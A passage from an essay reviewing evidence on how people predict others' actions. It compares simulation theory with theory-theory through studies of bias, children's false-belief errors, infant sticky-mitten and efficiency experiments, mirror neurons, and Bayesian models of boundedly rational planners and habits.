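Short and Riggs say that people remember their own actions more easily than their spouse's, and so claim too much responsibility for both good and bad events. They think the observers failed to simulate this effect of memory. But observers who only left it out should have expected accurate answers, or answers biased equally for both kinds of event. These observers expected people to play down their part in bad events, and that expectation must have had another source. When Kruger and Gilovich asked the students for their reasons, 83% mentioned a self-serving motive for at least one kind of event. Stated reasons aren't always the real ones, but these fit the mistake much better than a failure to simulate memory does.

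Saxe treats expecting too much rationality and expecting too much self-interest as opposite errors, but the rationality principle could produce both. An observer who thinks that people mainly want to look good, and that they pursue their aims efficiently, will expect them to take credit and avoid blame. The principle doesn't specify what people want, so the observer needs a separate belief about that.

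### What children think an ignorant person will do

In a standard experiment, a puppet called Maxi puts his chocolate in a box. While he is out playing, his mother moves it to the cupboard. Five-year-olds correctly say that Maxi will look in the box, but many three- and four-year-olds say he will look in the cupboard. Davies thinks both simulation theorists and theory-theorists can explain this. Simulation theorists say the younger children can't yet imagine a point of view so different from their own, and theory-theorists say the children's theory of mind is still too simple.

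Ted Ruffman designed an experiment in which a simulating child and a theorizing child should make different mistakes. One dish held red and green pieces, and another held only yellow ones. A child and another onlooker saw a piece from the red and green dish go into a bag, but only the child knew that it was green. The experimenter then asked the child what colour the onlooker thought it was. The best answer is that he doesn't know, or that he thinks it's red or green. A simulating child who failed to set aside her own knowledge should say "green", but most four-year-olds said "red".

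Saxe attributes the children's mistakes to a false rule they applied, "ignorance means you get it wrong". She says simulation theorists who blame wrong inputs must also explain why the inputs were wrong in this particular way.

Short and Riggs try to explain the mistake without the rule. On their account, the child first represents the onlooker's knowledge by telling herself to ignore that the piece is green. She then looks for an answer among the colours in the dish, but the instruction to ignore also stops her from answering "green", which leaves only red. The fault would then be in the process rather than its inputs. If they are right, children should stop making the mistake when they get better at controlling what they suppress, including in tasks that have nothing to do with minds. Saxe's explanation gives us no reason to expect this.

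Children also make mistakes about how people come to know things. In a study by Jean Burr and Barbara Hofer, one puppet could see an object but not touch it, while another could touch it but not see it. The experimenters asked whether each puppet could tell, for example, that water was warm, and encouraged the children to do what the puppet was doing. Three-year-olds did no better than chance. They had just looked at the water or felt it themselves, so using that experience should have given them the answer. Saxe attributes the mistake to the children's theory that any contact with an object reveals everything about it.

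She also points out that children understand that other people want different things at least a year before they understand that other people believe different things, though they have had both beliefs and desires all along. Davies reports a similar difference in memory, with some children who can't say what they used to believe still able to say what they used to want. Simulation theorists therefore have to explain why a desire is easier to set aside than a belief. Gordon's view that people treat the facts as shared by default suggests a partial answer. A child who believes that the chocolate is in the cupboard may see this as just how things are, while her liking for chocolate is more obviously her own.

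### Mistakes that start from oneself

People also overestimate how much of their own knowledge others share, which psychologists call the *curse of knowledge*. The chess player makes this egocentric error if he expects his opponent to see his trap. Saxe accepts that simulation theory easily explains the error.

Lee Ross and colleagues found a similar pattern in people's choices in 1977. They asked students to walk around campus wearing a large sign that read "REPENT", and to estimate what percentage of other students would agree to do it. Those who agreed guessed 60% on average, and those who refused guessed 27%. Short and Riggs ask what could be stronger evidence for simulation theory than people overestimating how similar others are to them.

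The evidence isn't that strong, because a student could get these estimates without simulating anyone. Suppose he has no idea how many students would wear the sign, and considers every percentage equally likely. His own choice is a sample of one, which is small but still a reason to adjust his estimate. By Bayes' rule, he should estimate that two-thirds of students would wear the sign if he agreed to, and one-third if he refused. These figures differ by 33 percentage points, the same as the two groups' estimates.

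Theory-theorists can explain misplaced beliefs too. Stich and Nichols imagine Nichols using a theory to predict who Stich would expect to become president if the president died. The answer depends on many of Stich's other beliefs, and Nichols would naturally assume they match his own. Short and Riggs reply that simulation explains this more simply, because a simulating observer starts from his own beliefs anyway. They may be right, but the curse of knowledge and the estimates about the sign can't show by themselves that people simulate. Giving the observer a mug of his own, as suggested earlier, would be a better test.

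### Can the wrong-input reply be tested?

Blaming the inputs is sometimes a good reply. Harris and Goldman named two specific differences between the students and Langer's customers, and Nichols and colleagues could remove both in their next experiment. The reply becomes a problem when simulation theorists identify the missing input only after seeing the mistake, because people's situations always differ in some way and the theorists could always find a difference to blame.

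A later change in the argument makes simulation theory even harder to refute. In *Cognitive Penetrability Rationality and Restricted Simulation*, Stich and Nichols concede to Heal that false beliefs can affect simulations too. Suppose an observer simulates a woman deciding on a job offer and concludes that she will refuse it. If he has heard that her friend expects her to accept, he may discard the result. A false belief about her religion could also give him the wrong inputs, or he could be so angry about something else that he doesn't decide as she would. So an experiment doesn't refute simulation theory just by showing that ignorance or false beliefs affect people's predictions. But Stich and Nichols knew of no particular belief or mood that would explain the experimental results, and Heal agreed that such an explanation was unlikely.

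Theory-theorists can protect their view just as easily. If observers fail to predict an effect, theory-theorists can say that the observers' theory leaves it out, and if observers succeed, that their theory includes it. Saxe partly avoids this problem by comparing people's mistakes with what they say they believe about minds, as in the marriage study.

Saxe says that Nichols and Stich later proposed, in *Mindreading* (2003), presuming that people simulate when they predict accurately and don't when they predict inaccurately. They note that people are good at predicting one another's inferences and bad at predicting biased decisions. Saxe objects that people use a simplified theory precisely when it usually gives the right answer, so accurate predictions can come from a theory too. If accuracy is our only evidence of which method people used, the presumption also has the fault that Stich and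 Nichols found in Heal's appeal to rationality.

Short and Riggs's explanation can be tested. If observers fail because they are calmer than the people they are predicting, their predictions should improve when their emotional states are more alike. Short and Riggs support this with a 1975 study by Ross and colleagues, who told participants how well they had distinguished real suicide notes from fake ones, then revealed that the scores were made up. The participants kept believing in their ability or lack of it. Stich and Nichols found that their own students usually failed to predict this. But in the original study, observers who watched through a one-way mirror also kept believing that the successful participants were better at the task.

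This shows that watching closely can produce the bias in an observer. It doesn't show that observers can use the bias to predict someone else, because these observers judged the participants' ability rather than predicting what they would believe. The obvious next step is to ask for that prediction too.

As with inverse planning, a model that fits people's predictions wouldn't be enough. Stuchlý, Bavard and Gluth make this point about models in which a person accumulates evidence for each option until there is enough to choose one. Researchers developed these models to describe people's own decisions, and have also used them successfully to describe how people predict others' decisions.

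A better experiment would begin with a reliably reproducible effect, such as the endowment effect, and confirm that people like the observers show it. The researchers would specify beforehand what an observer needs to know and feel to simulate the effect. Then they would describe one condition to some observers and both conditions to others. Observers who simulate should predict the effect better when they know of only one condition, because they are then in nearly the same position as the participants. Observers who use a theory should do at least as well when they see both, because comparing the conditions shows them which factor the researchers varied.

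## Predicting actions the observer cannot perform

An observer's mistakes can show whether his own quirks affect his predictions. Another test is whether he can predict actions he can't perform. He should do badly at this only if he predicts by reusing his own action system. If he instead assumes that people act efficiently, he just needs to know the goal, the obstacles and roughly how much effort each option would take the other person.

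Suppose a man who can't swim sees a woman swimming towards a drifting boat, with a bed of weeds in between. He expects her to go around the weeds. He has no motor plan for the front crawl, so he can't be running one offline. But he might still be simulating her, because he can imagine wanting the boat and choose a route across the water as he would across a crowded square. Cases like this therefore mainly test motor simulation, the idea that people understand and predict an action by activating the plans they would use to carry it out. They are a much weaker test of whether people simulate decisions, such as a chess player's choice of whether to take a pawn, because simulating a decision doesn't require a motor plan.

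Most of the evidence comes from infants, who spend their first months watching people do things they can't yet do.

### Sticky mittens

Infants start to pick things up at about four or five months. Amy Needham and colleagues gave three-month-olds this experience by putting them in Velcro-covered mittens and offering them toys covered with matching Velcro, which stuck to the mittens on contact.

*Action experience alters 3-month-old infants' perception of others' actions* (Sommerville, Woodward and Needham, 2005) used the mittens to test whether acting changes how infants see other people's actions. Half of the three-month-olds played with the mittens for 200 seconds and then watched someone reach repeatedly for one of two toys. The other half watched first. The experimenters then swapped the toys, as in Woodward's study of six-month-olds. Infants who had already used the mittens looked longer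 when the person reached for the other toy than when she reached to a new place for the same one. Infants who had only watched showed no such difference.

In *Learning from their own actions*, Gerson and Woodward tested whether infants only needed to see the toys move. They compared 30 infants who used the mittens with 30 who watched someone else move the toys, and found the effect only in those who had used the mittens.

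Sommerville and Woodward (2005), in *Pulling out the intentional structure of action*, studied infants pulling a cloth to bring a toy within reach, a skill they acquire without special equipment. Someone who sees a hand grasp the cloth has to realise that the person wants the toy. Ten-month-olds who systematically pulled the cloth to get the toy were also better at identifying this goal when another person did it. But this is a correlation, and an infant who understands that pulling the cloth moves the toy will find both tasks easier, whether or not she simulates the other person.

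The mitten studies avoid this problem because the experimenters decided which infants got the experience. But the effect disappears if the person in the film reaches for toys the infants haven't handled, or doesn't wear the same mittens. This is easier to explain if infants have learned only what this mitten does to this toy than if they have learned what a goal is. It is also compatible with motor simulation, since an infant who has succeeded only with these mittens and toys has no other successful reaches to reuse.

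It also isn't clear that the mittens improve infants' reaching. *The sticky mittens paradigm* (van den Berg and Gredebäck, 2020) reviewed the 17 studies that followed the first one and found good support for an effect on how infants perceive actions, but weak support for an effect on their own movements. Of five studies that collected new data on reaching and grasping, two found an immediate improvement, one found a delayed improvement in grasping only, and two found none. In one of the last two, infants reached more after training with mittens that didn't stick. Researchers in Sweden later gave infants two weeks of daily training and found no increase in reaching or grasping (*A Pre‐registered sticky mittens study*).

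This is a problem for the simplest simulation reading, in which infants acquire a skill and then use it to interpret other people. Sommerville and colleagues found a change in perception after less than four minutes with the mittens, while another group found no reliable change in reaching after nine minutes. The infants did get hold of toys while wearing the mittens, so they may have gained a temporary ability, but they may also have learned something about hands and toys.

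### A barrier the infants never reached over

To find out what infants get from the mittens, Skerry, Carey and Spelke (2013) combined them with the efficiency test (*First-person action experience reveals sensitivity to action efficiency in prereaching infants*). Twenty infants aged three months spent three minutes with sticky mittens and toys on an open table. Another 20 had mittens that didn't stick, and 20 had no training. All 60 then watched a person reach in an arc over a barrier to take a ball. After the barrier was removed, the person reached either along the same arc or straight for the ball.

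Only the infants with sticky mittens looked longer at the arc. In a second comparison, all 52 infants used sticky mittens, but half saw a first film in which the barrier stood behind the ball and blocked nothing. These infants showed no preference, while the others again looked longer at the arc. The difference between the two groups was only just significant (p = 0.045), but it matches the results with older infants and jumping circles.

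Neither account predicts this result without further assumptions. The infants had only ever reached across an open table, so if they understood a reach by matching it to one of their own movements, they would have had nothing to match to the arc. Three minutes of training without a barrier also can't have taught them that people reach over obstacles and stop doing so once the obstacles are gone. But the untrained infants saw the same barrier, ball and hand, and apparently formed no expectation. If knowing the constraints is enough, they should have done as well as the trained infants.

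Skerry and colleagues reply that the untrained infants didn't know the goal. An observer can't judge whether a reach is efficient without knowing what it's for, and an infant who has never picked anything up may not realise that a hand moving towards a ball is about to take it. Using the mittens taught the trained infants the goal, and they applied an assumption of efficiency that they already had. This explanation favours the rationality principle, but Skerry and colleagues proposed it after seeing the results. If it is right, infants with no practice should pass the test when the goal is easier to recognise.

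Skerry and colleagues' results count against explanations based on matching movements, but not against every kind of reuse. A simulation theorist can still object that the infants may have reused a planner that can find routes it has never taken. Some theorists also use "motor simulation" broadly enough to include knowledge of how movements affect objects, and Skerry and colleagues consider such accounts broadly consistent with their own.

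### Making the goal easier to see

Liu, Brooks and Spelke (2019), in *Origins of the concepts cause, cost, and goal in prereaching infants*, tested 152 three-month-olds without giving any of them mittens. In some films a person picked up a ball, and in others she touched it with her fingertips and it lit up. As before, the infants first watched her reach in an arc, usually over a barrier. Then, with nothing in the way, she reached either in an arc or directly.

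| What the infants saw | Number of infants | Seconds looking at the arc | Seconds looking at the direct reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gloved hand picks up the ball | 20 | 18.0 | 16.8 |
| Bare hand picks up the ball | 20 | 9.7 | 8.0 |
| Ball lights up when touched | 20 | 15.4 | 12.4 |
| Same, but the barrier had blocked nothing | 20 | 8.8 | 10.1 |
| Ball lights up without being touched | 20 | 15.3 | 16.4 |
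| Repeat: ball lights up when touched | 26 | 12.2 | 7.8 |
| Repeat: ball lights up without being touched | 26 | 11.4 | 12.9 |

Infants looked reliably longer at the arc when the hand lit the ball by touching it, but not when the hand stopped two centimetres short and the ball lit up half a second later. Adults and older infants don't see one event as causing another across such a gap. The three-month-olds therefore seem to have expected efficiency only when they could see what the reach accomplished, as Skerry and colleagues' explanation implies. The researchers preregistered the repeat, publishing their method and analysis plan beforehand, and the experimenters didn't know which films each infant was watching.

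The infants also looked somewhat longer at the arc when a bare hand picked up the ball. In an exploratory comparison with Skerry and colleagues' untrained infants, this preference grew as more of the hand became visible, from mitten to glove to bare hand. So the actor's mitten may have made those untrained infants look less capable than they were.

Liu and colleagues conclude that infants can understand others who cause changes in objects without first causing such changes themselves. This may be a little too strong, because although three-month-olds can't pick up a ball, they do bump into things and bat them away. Touching a ball is closer to what they can do than lifting it, so a simulation theorist could say they understood the films in the order we would expect from their own abilities. The bare-handed result is evidence against that explanation, but it's the weakest of the positive results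 (p = 0.043).

The infants may also have learned about reaching by watching people for three months. In that case they wouldn't need practice, but the assumption of efficiency wouldn't have to be innate. Or they may not have expected efficiency at all, and looked longer at the arced reach because they noticed that the barrier was missing. This explanation isn't much simpler, because they would have to notice the change only when the barrier had been in the hand's way and the hand had an effect on the ball. Liu and colleagues suggest comparing solid walls with arches, which an arm can pass through.

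Practice seems to help. Liu and colleagues pooled their experiments with the five by Skerry and colleagues and found that infants were sensitive to efficiency without training, but more robustly if they had used sticky mittens or could see the action's effect. Van den Berg and Gredebäck list Liu and colleagues' paper as one of six independent studies showing that training affects perception, although the infants in Liu and colleagues' own experiments had no training.

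### Bodies unlike the observer's

Defenders of motor simulation can always suggest that infants have had some relevant practice with an action, but this is harder to argue when nobody can perform it. Victoria Southgate, Mark Johnson and Gergely Csibra reported in 2008 that unnecessary movements surprised infants more than an arm that bent around an obstacle in a way no real arm could. If infants used their own arms as the model, the impossible arm should have surprised them more.

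The infants accepted the movement, perhaps because they didn't know that arms can't bend like that. This is what we would expect if they assumed efficiency, since an observer who does so will accept the movement unless he knows it's impossible. An infant who interprets a reach by running her own motor system wouldn't need that knowledge to reject the movement, because her motor system can't produce it.

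*Infants rationally infer the goals of other people's reaches* (Woo, 2023) points out that infants also treat jumping over a barrier and climbing a hill as aimed at a goal, months or years before they can do either themselves. One reply is that these infants have already begun to reach for things and may be extending by analogy what they learned from reaching. This is why three-month-olds matter so much to the argument, even though their looking times are harder to interpret.

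Adults born without arms could help here because they never acquire the ability to perform hand actions. Gilles Vannuscorps and Alfonso Caramazza studied such adults in 2016 and argued from their findings against motor simulation. If these adults can predict what a hand will do, they can't be relying on a motor plan for their own hands. But they have watched other people's hands all their lives, and they may do with their feet or mouths what others do with their hands. So even if they predict correctly, we still wouldn't know whether they assume that people act efficiently, remember what people usually do, or imagine making the decision themselves.

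### What mirror neurons add

In macaque monkeys, some cells in the premotor cortex, which helps to plan actions, fire both when the monkey grasps something and when it sees someone else grasp something. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Vittorio Gallese and Alvin Goldman were the first to connect these mirror neurons with simulation theory, in 1998. They proposed that the observer works backwards from a movement to its goal by trying out different goals in his own action-planning system until one fits.

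Saxe (2009), in *The neural evidence for simulation is weaker than I think you think*, thinks observers do engage their own motor systems, but doubts whether mirror neurons represent another individual's intentions. Stimulating a mirror neuron makes a monkey carry out a coherent sequence of movements, so the cells plausibly serve the monkey's own actions first.

Two experiments suggest that mirror neurons respond to more than visible movement. In one, a screen hid the end of a person's reach. The neurons fired when she was reaching for an object but not when she was only miming, although by then the two looked the same. In the other, some of the neurons responded differently depending on whether a person reaching for food was going to eat it or put it in a container, even before the movements visibly differed. Saxe replies that the actions differed physically in both experiments, because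 an object was behind the screen only when the reach was real, and the food went to a mouth in one case and a container in the other. The neurons may represent the whole sequence of movements without representing what anyone wants.

Saxe proposes a test in which a woman sees an apple on a table, and then something blocks her view. A monkey watches as the apple is taken away and the woman reaches for where it was. Any human observer would say she is trying to take the apple. Saxe predicts that the monkey's mirror neurons would not respond, just as they don't respond to a mime.

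If she's right, mirror neurons don't explain how people ascribe intentions. They could still help predict actions, because an observer can expect a hand to close on an apple without thinking about anyone's state of mind.

Csibra's 2007 account, like Pierre Jacob's, reverses Gallese and Goldman's order. The observer might first identify the goal by working out what the movement would efficiently achieve, and his motor system then predicts the coming movement. This fits both experiments, because the monkey must already have registered that there was an object to take for the cells to respond to the hidden grasp but not to the mime.

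If an observer who can't perform an action has to match the movement before he can identify the goal, he should have trouble with both. If he identifies the goal first, as Csibra proposes, he should know what the action is for but be worse at anticipating its details, such as when the fingers will close. The finding that infants accepted the impossible arm is evidence for Csibra's order. Kanakogi and Itakura found that six-month-olds who could reach and grasp were better at predicting the goals of other people's reaches than less skilled infants of the same age. This could fit either order, because a less skilled infant might work out the goal and still be too slow to anticipate the hand's arrival.

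Csibra's proposal still includes a role for simulation. In this account, people don't need their motor systems to infer goals from actions, but they use these systems to predict the next movement from a known goal. The chess player also reasons from a known goal, though he is predicting a choice rather than a movement.

### What practice could teach

If wearing the mittens doesn't enable infants to simulate other people's actions, it must teach them something else. By acting, they could learn which goals are likely, what actions do to objects or how much effort actions take. An observer needs to know all three to predict what people will do by assuming they act efficiently.

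Small changes in these beliefs can make a large difference. Suppose an infant thinks there is a 10% chance that a hand moving near a ball is going to take it. She sees the hand go over a barrier towards the ball, which she considers 90% likely if it's going to take the ball and 30% likely if it's just waving about. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it's going to take the ball rises to 25%. After three minutes of collecting toys with her own hands, she might start from 50%, and the same reach would raise the probability to 75%.

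Suppose that, with the barrier removed, she considers a direct reach 88% likely if the hand's goal is the ball and 50% likely if it isn't. She should then consider a direct reach about 60% likely before practice and almost 80% likely afterwards. These numbers are invented, but they show how practice with the mittens could produce the expectation in Skerry and colleagues' experiment without teaching her anything new about efficiency.

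Skerry and colleagues think the infants more likely learned what hands can do to objects. Infants in both mitten groups could touch the toys, but only those with sticky mittens could easily pick them up. Rakison and Krogh's study of four-and-a-half-month-olds supports this. After using sticky mittens, infants who watched one ball run into another could detect which was the cause, while infants whose mittens didn't stick could not. The effect didn't extend to new situations, but a ball has no motor plan or decision to simulate, so the infants must have learned something about causes.

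Infants might also learn from their own reaching that longer paths take more effort. To apply this to someone else, an infant would have to make the like-me assumption, in this case that the other person's arm is like hers. She would be using her own experience as evidence about effort, which isn't yet simulation, because simulation would reuse her motor system for each prediction. Csibra and Gergely argue that reasoning from efficiency requires knowledge of objects and bodies, so it should improve with experience, just as simulation should.

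Woo raises a deeper objection to the idea that infants learn what goals are by acting. If an infant experiences only light, sound and movement, how does she come to understand that her own movements have goals? This is a problem for anyone who thinks she first recognises a goal in herself and then ascribes it to others, as Goldman's version of simulation theory suggests. It's less of a problem for Gordon, who thinks she can use her own decision-making without first recognising what it's doing.

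A better way to distinguish knowledge from simulation would be to take an ability away temporarily. A man with his arm in plaster still knows that reaching over a barrier takes more effort than reaching straight for a cup. If he predicts other people's reaches from this knowledge, the plaster shouldn't affect his predictions. If his predictions about reaches got worse while he wore it and recovered afterwards, and his equally difficult predictions about leg movements stayed as accurate as before, he was probably predicting reaches with the system that moves his own arm.

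## Accounts that combine the two

Few people in the field now think that one method accounts for every prediction. *Towards fluid human-agent collaboration*, a 2025 paper on people working alongside machines, notes that recent accounts tend to combine theory and simulation. For example, someone might reason from effort to predict a robot but use his own decision-making to predict his brother.

Defenders of a combined account can explain any result by deciding afterwards whether people used simulation or another method. To be useful, the account has to specify in advance which method people use for which predictions.

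### Limits on what imagination can do

Jane Heal limits simulation to steps of thought that follow rationally or intelligibly from one another, so she wouldn't expect simulation to predict the price a mug owner would ask. She uses "rational" broadly, because people decide under pressure and properly rely on shortcuts, analogies and the habits of their communities.

Stich and Nichols object that this lets Heal adjust the limit to fit the results. For example, shoppers choosing among identical nightdresses tend to pick one from the right-hand end, which observers don't expect. Heal calls the preference irrational, but she had no way to classify it in advance.

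*Cognitive Penetrability Rationality and Restricted Simulation* drops the appeal to rationality and leaves it to experiments to show which mental mechanisms imagined beliefs and desires can engage. The paper concedes that this version doesn't predict any particular mistake and can explain every mistake afterwards. But the version does imply that a patient whose own decisions have become bizarre after brain damage should mispredict other people's decisions in a similar way. If she predicted them very well, that would be evidence against even this restricted kind of simulation.

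Stich and Nichols also distinguish offline simulation from what they call actual-situation simulation, which is much less controversial and requires no pretending. An Ames room, for example, is a distorted room that can make a dog look larger than a man. A person can predict how it will look to a friend by looking through the peephole himself. Heal's arithmetic example is also actual-situation simulation, because the predictor really does the sum. So is predicting which sentences a friend will call grammatical, since the predictor can read them himself. Success at such tasks doesn't show that anyone can make a decision offline.

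### Theory first or simulation first

Nichols and Stich developed their own hybrid in *Mindreading* (2003). It relies mainly on a theory but uses simulation to predict what people will infer. The observer predicts what his friend will conclude from a dry tap by drawing the conclusion himself, but he also needs stored information about people to predict what she will do about it.

This would explain why people predict each other's inferences better than their biased decisions. But observers also failed to predict that people would keep a discredited belief in their skill at spotting fake suicide notes. Simulation should handle that prediction, because it is about what people will believe. Nichols and Stich could answer that the process that preserves a discredited belief isn't an inference, or that imagined beliefs don't engage it. They would then need a way to identify such processes without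 relying on whether observers predict them.

In Goldman's account, people predict others mainly by simulation and use theory to help choose the pretend inputs. For instance, an observer may need general knowledge about people to guess a voter's values from the way she dresses.

The risk is that the prediction comes entirely from the theory. Suppose an observer is predicting what the man who is offered 5 dollars for his mug will do, and knows a rule that owners want more for their possessions. He can pretend that the mug is worth 7 dollars to him and decide to refuse the offer, but he then uses his own decision-making only to find that 7 is more than 5. Goldman's account differs from theory-theory in an interesting way only when the observer's own decision-making contributes something that he didn't put into the inputs.

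Saxe accepts that observers often enter states that match another person's, and that they have mechanisms for ascribing mental states. But she finds no neural evidence that these mechanisms get their input from the matching states, as Goldman's account requires.

Saxe proposes a different division in *The happiness of the fish* (Saxe, 2009). People use sensorimotor mechanisms to plan, carry out and perceive actions as they happen, and a theory of mind to explain and predict them. They use each for their own actions and for other people's. If Saxe is right, a gap in people's theory of mind should also mislead them about their own future choices. The students who underestimated the price at which they would sell a mug made this kind of mistake, although a simulation theorist can say they failed to imagine owning it.

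### Comparing one condition with two

Josef Perner argued against simulation theory in the early 1990s but later defended a hybrid version of it with Anton Kühberger. Their approach relies on an experimental test for when people simulate. *Predicting Others Through Simulation or by Theory?* (Perner, Gschaider and colleagues, 1999) had introduced the test for cases in which observers predict an effect correctly. It compares observers who hear about one condition of an experiment with observers who hear about both, as suggested earlier for the endowment effect. Hearing about both should help only those who use a theory.

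The method gave different results for different tasks. In two experiments on how the choice of response scale biases people's answers, observers predicted a stronger bias when they saw the two scales side by side, which suggests they used a theory. In a third experiment, observers predicted a larger difference between free and constrained estimates when they considered each condition separately, which suggests they used simulation.

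This is better evidence for a hybrid than a list of what people predict well and badly, because accuracy doesn't show which method people used. The test still relies on an assumption about how a comparison affects each kind of observer. An observer who sees both conditions might also guess what the experimenters expect to find. These experiments were about answers to questions, so someone would need to repeat them with actions, such as selling a mug.

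### Fast prediction and flexible prediction

Csibra and Gergely describe three ways of predicting others, which differ in speed and in how familiar the action or goal must be. The fastest way to predict an action or its goal is to recall a stored link between the two, which is enough for routines. Observers simulate when the person they are watching has to adapt to the situation, as the friend does when the tap is dry. Reasoning from efficiency is slower, but it also works for non-human agents and for goals the observer has never had.

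They illustrate learning a new goal with the example of a friend who repeatedly pours hot coffee from one cup into another, washes the first cup, pours the coffee back, and washes the second. An observer who asks what would make him do this himself may find no answer, or a wrong one. If he instead looks for a result that would justify the effort, he may notice that the coffee is now cool enough to drink. The friend was in a hurry and didn't want to dilute the coffee. The observer has then learned both a goal and a way to achieve it.

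An observer can also use the methods together. A stored link can provide a quick guess, which the observer can check with the slower methods, and the observer can store their answer as a new link. Csibra and Gergely think it's a mistake to ask which method is the real basis of understanding actions. They compare the question to asking whether people see depth by shading or by noticing that one object blocks another.

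Their claim about speed makes the division testable. Time pressure should harm an observer's predictions about a robot with an unfamiliar body more than equally difficult predictions about a person. If it doesn't, the observer probably isn't using a fast method for people and a slow one for robots. The infant experiments can't settle this, because most measured how long infants looked at an action rather than how quickly they predicted it.

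### A planner that makes mistakes

Computer models offer another way to combine the accounts. In standard inverse planning, the agent's choices vary at random around the best plan. This poorly describes someone who locks himself out of his house because he hadn't planned as far ahead as coming home.

Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, put the limits into the planning itself. In one of their tasks, an agent walks through a maze to collect one of three gems. Some gems are behind locked doors, and each key works only once. The agent plans as follows:

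1. It draws a search budget at random, which is the number of positions it will explore before acting. Medium budgets are more likely than very small or very large ones.
2. It explores positions one at a time. Each has a score, which is the cost of getting there plus a rough estimate of the remaining distance to the goal. The probability of exploring a position next is proportional to exp(−score/γ).
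3. It stops when it reaches the goal or runs out of budget, and keeps the route to the last position it selected.
4. It follows this route without further thought until the route runs out or something unexpected happens. Then it plans again.

The number γ (gamma) controls how random the search is. If two positions score 6 and 7 and γ is 0.5, the agent explores the better one next with probability 0.88. If γ is 0.1, it almost always explores the better one next.

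To infer the goal, the observer works with many guesses at once:

1. Each guess starts with a possible goal, drawn from the observer's prior beliefs, and an empty plan.
2. As the agent moves, the observer extends a guess's plan by running the planner above, but only if the plan doesn't already cover the current step.
3. He gives more weight to guesses that match what he sees.
4. When a few guesses hold most of the weight, he drops poor guesses and copies good ones. He also tries out goals near the agent's current position, and new plans that start close to where a guess went wrong.
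5. The probability of a goal is the share of the total weight held by guesses with that goal.

This saves a lot of work because the observer doesn't need to find the best route to every gem beforehand. In the maze, the method visited about 2,100 states on average, while a standard method visited 250,000 without producing a usable answer.

### How well the limited planner fits people

In a pilot study, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues asked eight people to infer goals from ten routes, six of which were inefficient or failed. People's average judgements had a correlation of 0.89 with the model's, compared with 0.51 for standard inverse planning, even though the standard model had information about the routes in advance.

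Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents Within a Bayesian Theory*, tested the approach on more people. They gave the agent a rough estimate of distance that ignores locked doors, and added accidental actions. On one route, the agent wants a red gem behind two doors. It uses a key on the first door without collecting the two other keys, and gets stuck at the second. The 18 participants recognised the goal as soon as the first door opened, although the agent could no longer reach the gem. With standard inverse planning, the prediction shifted towards the yellow gem, the only one the agent could still reach without a key. Across all 16 routes, the model with this limited planner had a correlation of 0.87 with the participants' judgements.

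In a second task, 27 people watched an agent stack lettered blocks to spell one of five words. Here the model also assumed that the agent could confuse its goal with a similar one. When the agent spelled "paer", people thought it was trying to spell "pear". Standard inverse planning rated words like "reap" as more likely, which took fewer moves to reach from there. The full model's inferences had a correlation of 0.86 with people's.

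Simpler models sometimes did as well or better. In the maze, models that allowed only accidental actions fitted people's judgements slightly better on routes with such actions. In the block task, standard inverse planning handled short-sighted plans well, perhaps because the agent needed only one or two moves to undo them. Alanqary and colleagues also tuned every model to the same judgements they used to compare the models, though the full model still did better under most settings.

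People don't seem to reach these judgements by consciously diagnosing mistakes. In the block task, participants noticed 70% of the mistakes when asked, but correctly identified accidental actions only 20% of the time. They may still distinguish the kinds of mistake tacitly, as the model does.

Both studies asked people to infer goals from actions. *A computational framework for understanding embodied plans* (2026) also tests the reverse. Its 60 participants saw how an agent's blocks were arranged at the start and the end, and judged which of two first actions it had taken. Across goal and action judgements, the paper's model had a correlation of 0.88 with people's responses, higher than any alternative tested. The action task is closer to predicting what someone will do, but participants knew the outcome and had only two actions to choose from.

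Researchers still use the ideal planner. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025), for example, calculates how likely an action is from the cost of the best plan that could follow it. Assuming ideal planning may cause little error when tasks are simple enough for people to plan well.

### Human limits without reuse

If the rationality principle assumes a planner with human limits, it predicts some of the results that seemed to favour simulation. An observer who assumes perfect planning can't expect the agent to waste its key. One who simulates the agent might expect this because the nearest door would tempt him too. An observer who assumes limited planning would expect the same, but he doesn't have to feel the temptation or use his own planner, because he can represent the agent's limits separately from his own.

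The difference matters when one person plans better than the other. Suppose a chess player has set a trap that his opponent will notice only if she looks at least two moves ahead. He thinks there is a 70% chance that she will look only one move ahead, in which case she will fall for it 90% of the time. If she looks further, she will fall for it 10% of the time. He should expect her to fall for it with probability 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1, or 0.66. If he reuses his own planner without restricting it, he will see the trap and put the probability near 0.1. To reach 0.66 by simulation, he has to limit how far ahead he looks.

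If she does take the bait, he can also raise his probability that she looks only one move ahead from 0.7 to 0.63/0.66, or about 0.95. This helps him predict what she will do next, including in positions where the efficient move is hard to find.

But a limited planner also weakens one argument against simulation. A bare rule of efficiency takes almost no memory, while a model of how far people look ahead, which shortcuts they use and how they misspell words takes much more. Alanqary and colleagues had to supply the estimate that ignores doors. A human observer would have to learn such things about people, or get them without extra learning by using their own planning. Reusing one's own planning therefore becomes more attractive as the model has to include more human quirks.

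We could test this by teaching observers to count the keys before they plan a route through the maze, then asking them to predict the moves of agents they know haven't had this lesson. If observers reuse their own planning, they should start to expect fewer wasted keys. If they have a separate model of untrained people, their predictions should stay the same. A change in their predictions wouldn't prove that they reuse their own planning, because they might have decided that counting the keys is obvious to everyone. The experimenters would have to measure that belief too.

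The mathematics leaves open where the observer's expectations come from. In *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2025), a language model can supply the probability of each action in place of an explicit planner, without changing the rest of the calculation.

### Habits

A planner with limits still acts to reach a goal, but people also act from habit, which depends on what has brought rewards in the past. Suppose the friend making coffee knows that the water is off and turns the tap anyway. A false belief does not explain this, and neither do limits on her planning, because she could easily have planned to use the bottle.

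In *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind*, Gershman, Gerstenberg and colleagues (2016) argue that a theory of mind containing only rational planners would be "startlingly incomplete". They conclude from a series of studies that observers attribute habits as well as plans to others.

Attributing a habit is different from recalling what people usually do, which would lead an observer to expect anyone to turn the tap. An observer who attributes a habit will expect this of the friend, who has filled the machine there every morning for years, but not of a visitor who has never used the machine.

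Habits are also hard to predict by offline simulation. When the observer considers what he would do with the water off, he is already attending to a problem that his friend overlooked, so he will probably decide to use the bottle. To predict that his friend will try the tap, he seems to need some knowledge of when people act without thinking. He could have gained it by catching himself doing the same, but he would then be using his experience as evidence rather than rerunning the habit in simulation.

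### Apperly's objection to the question

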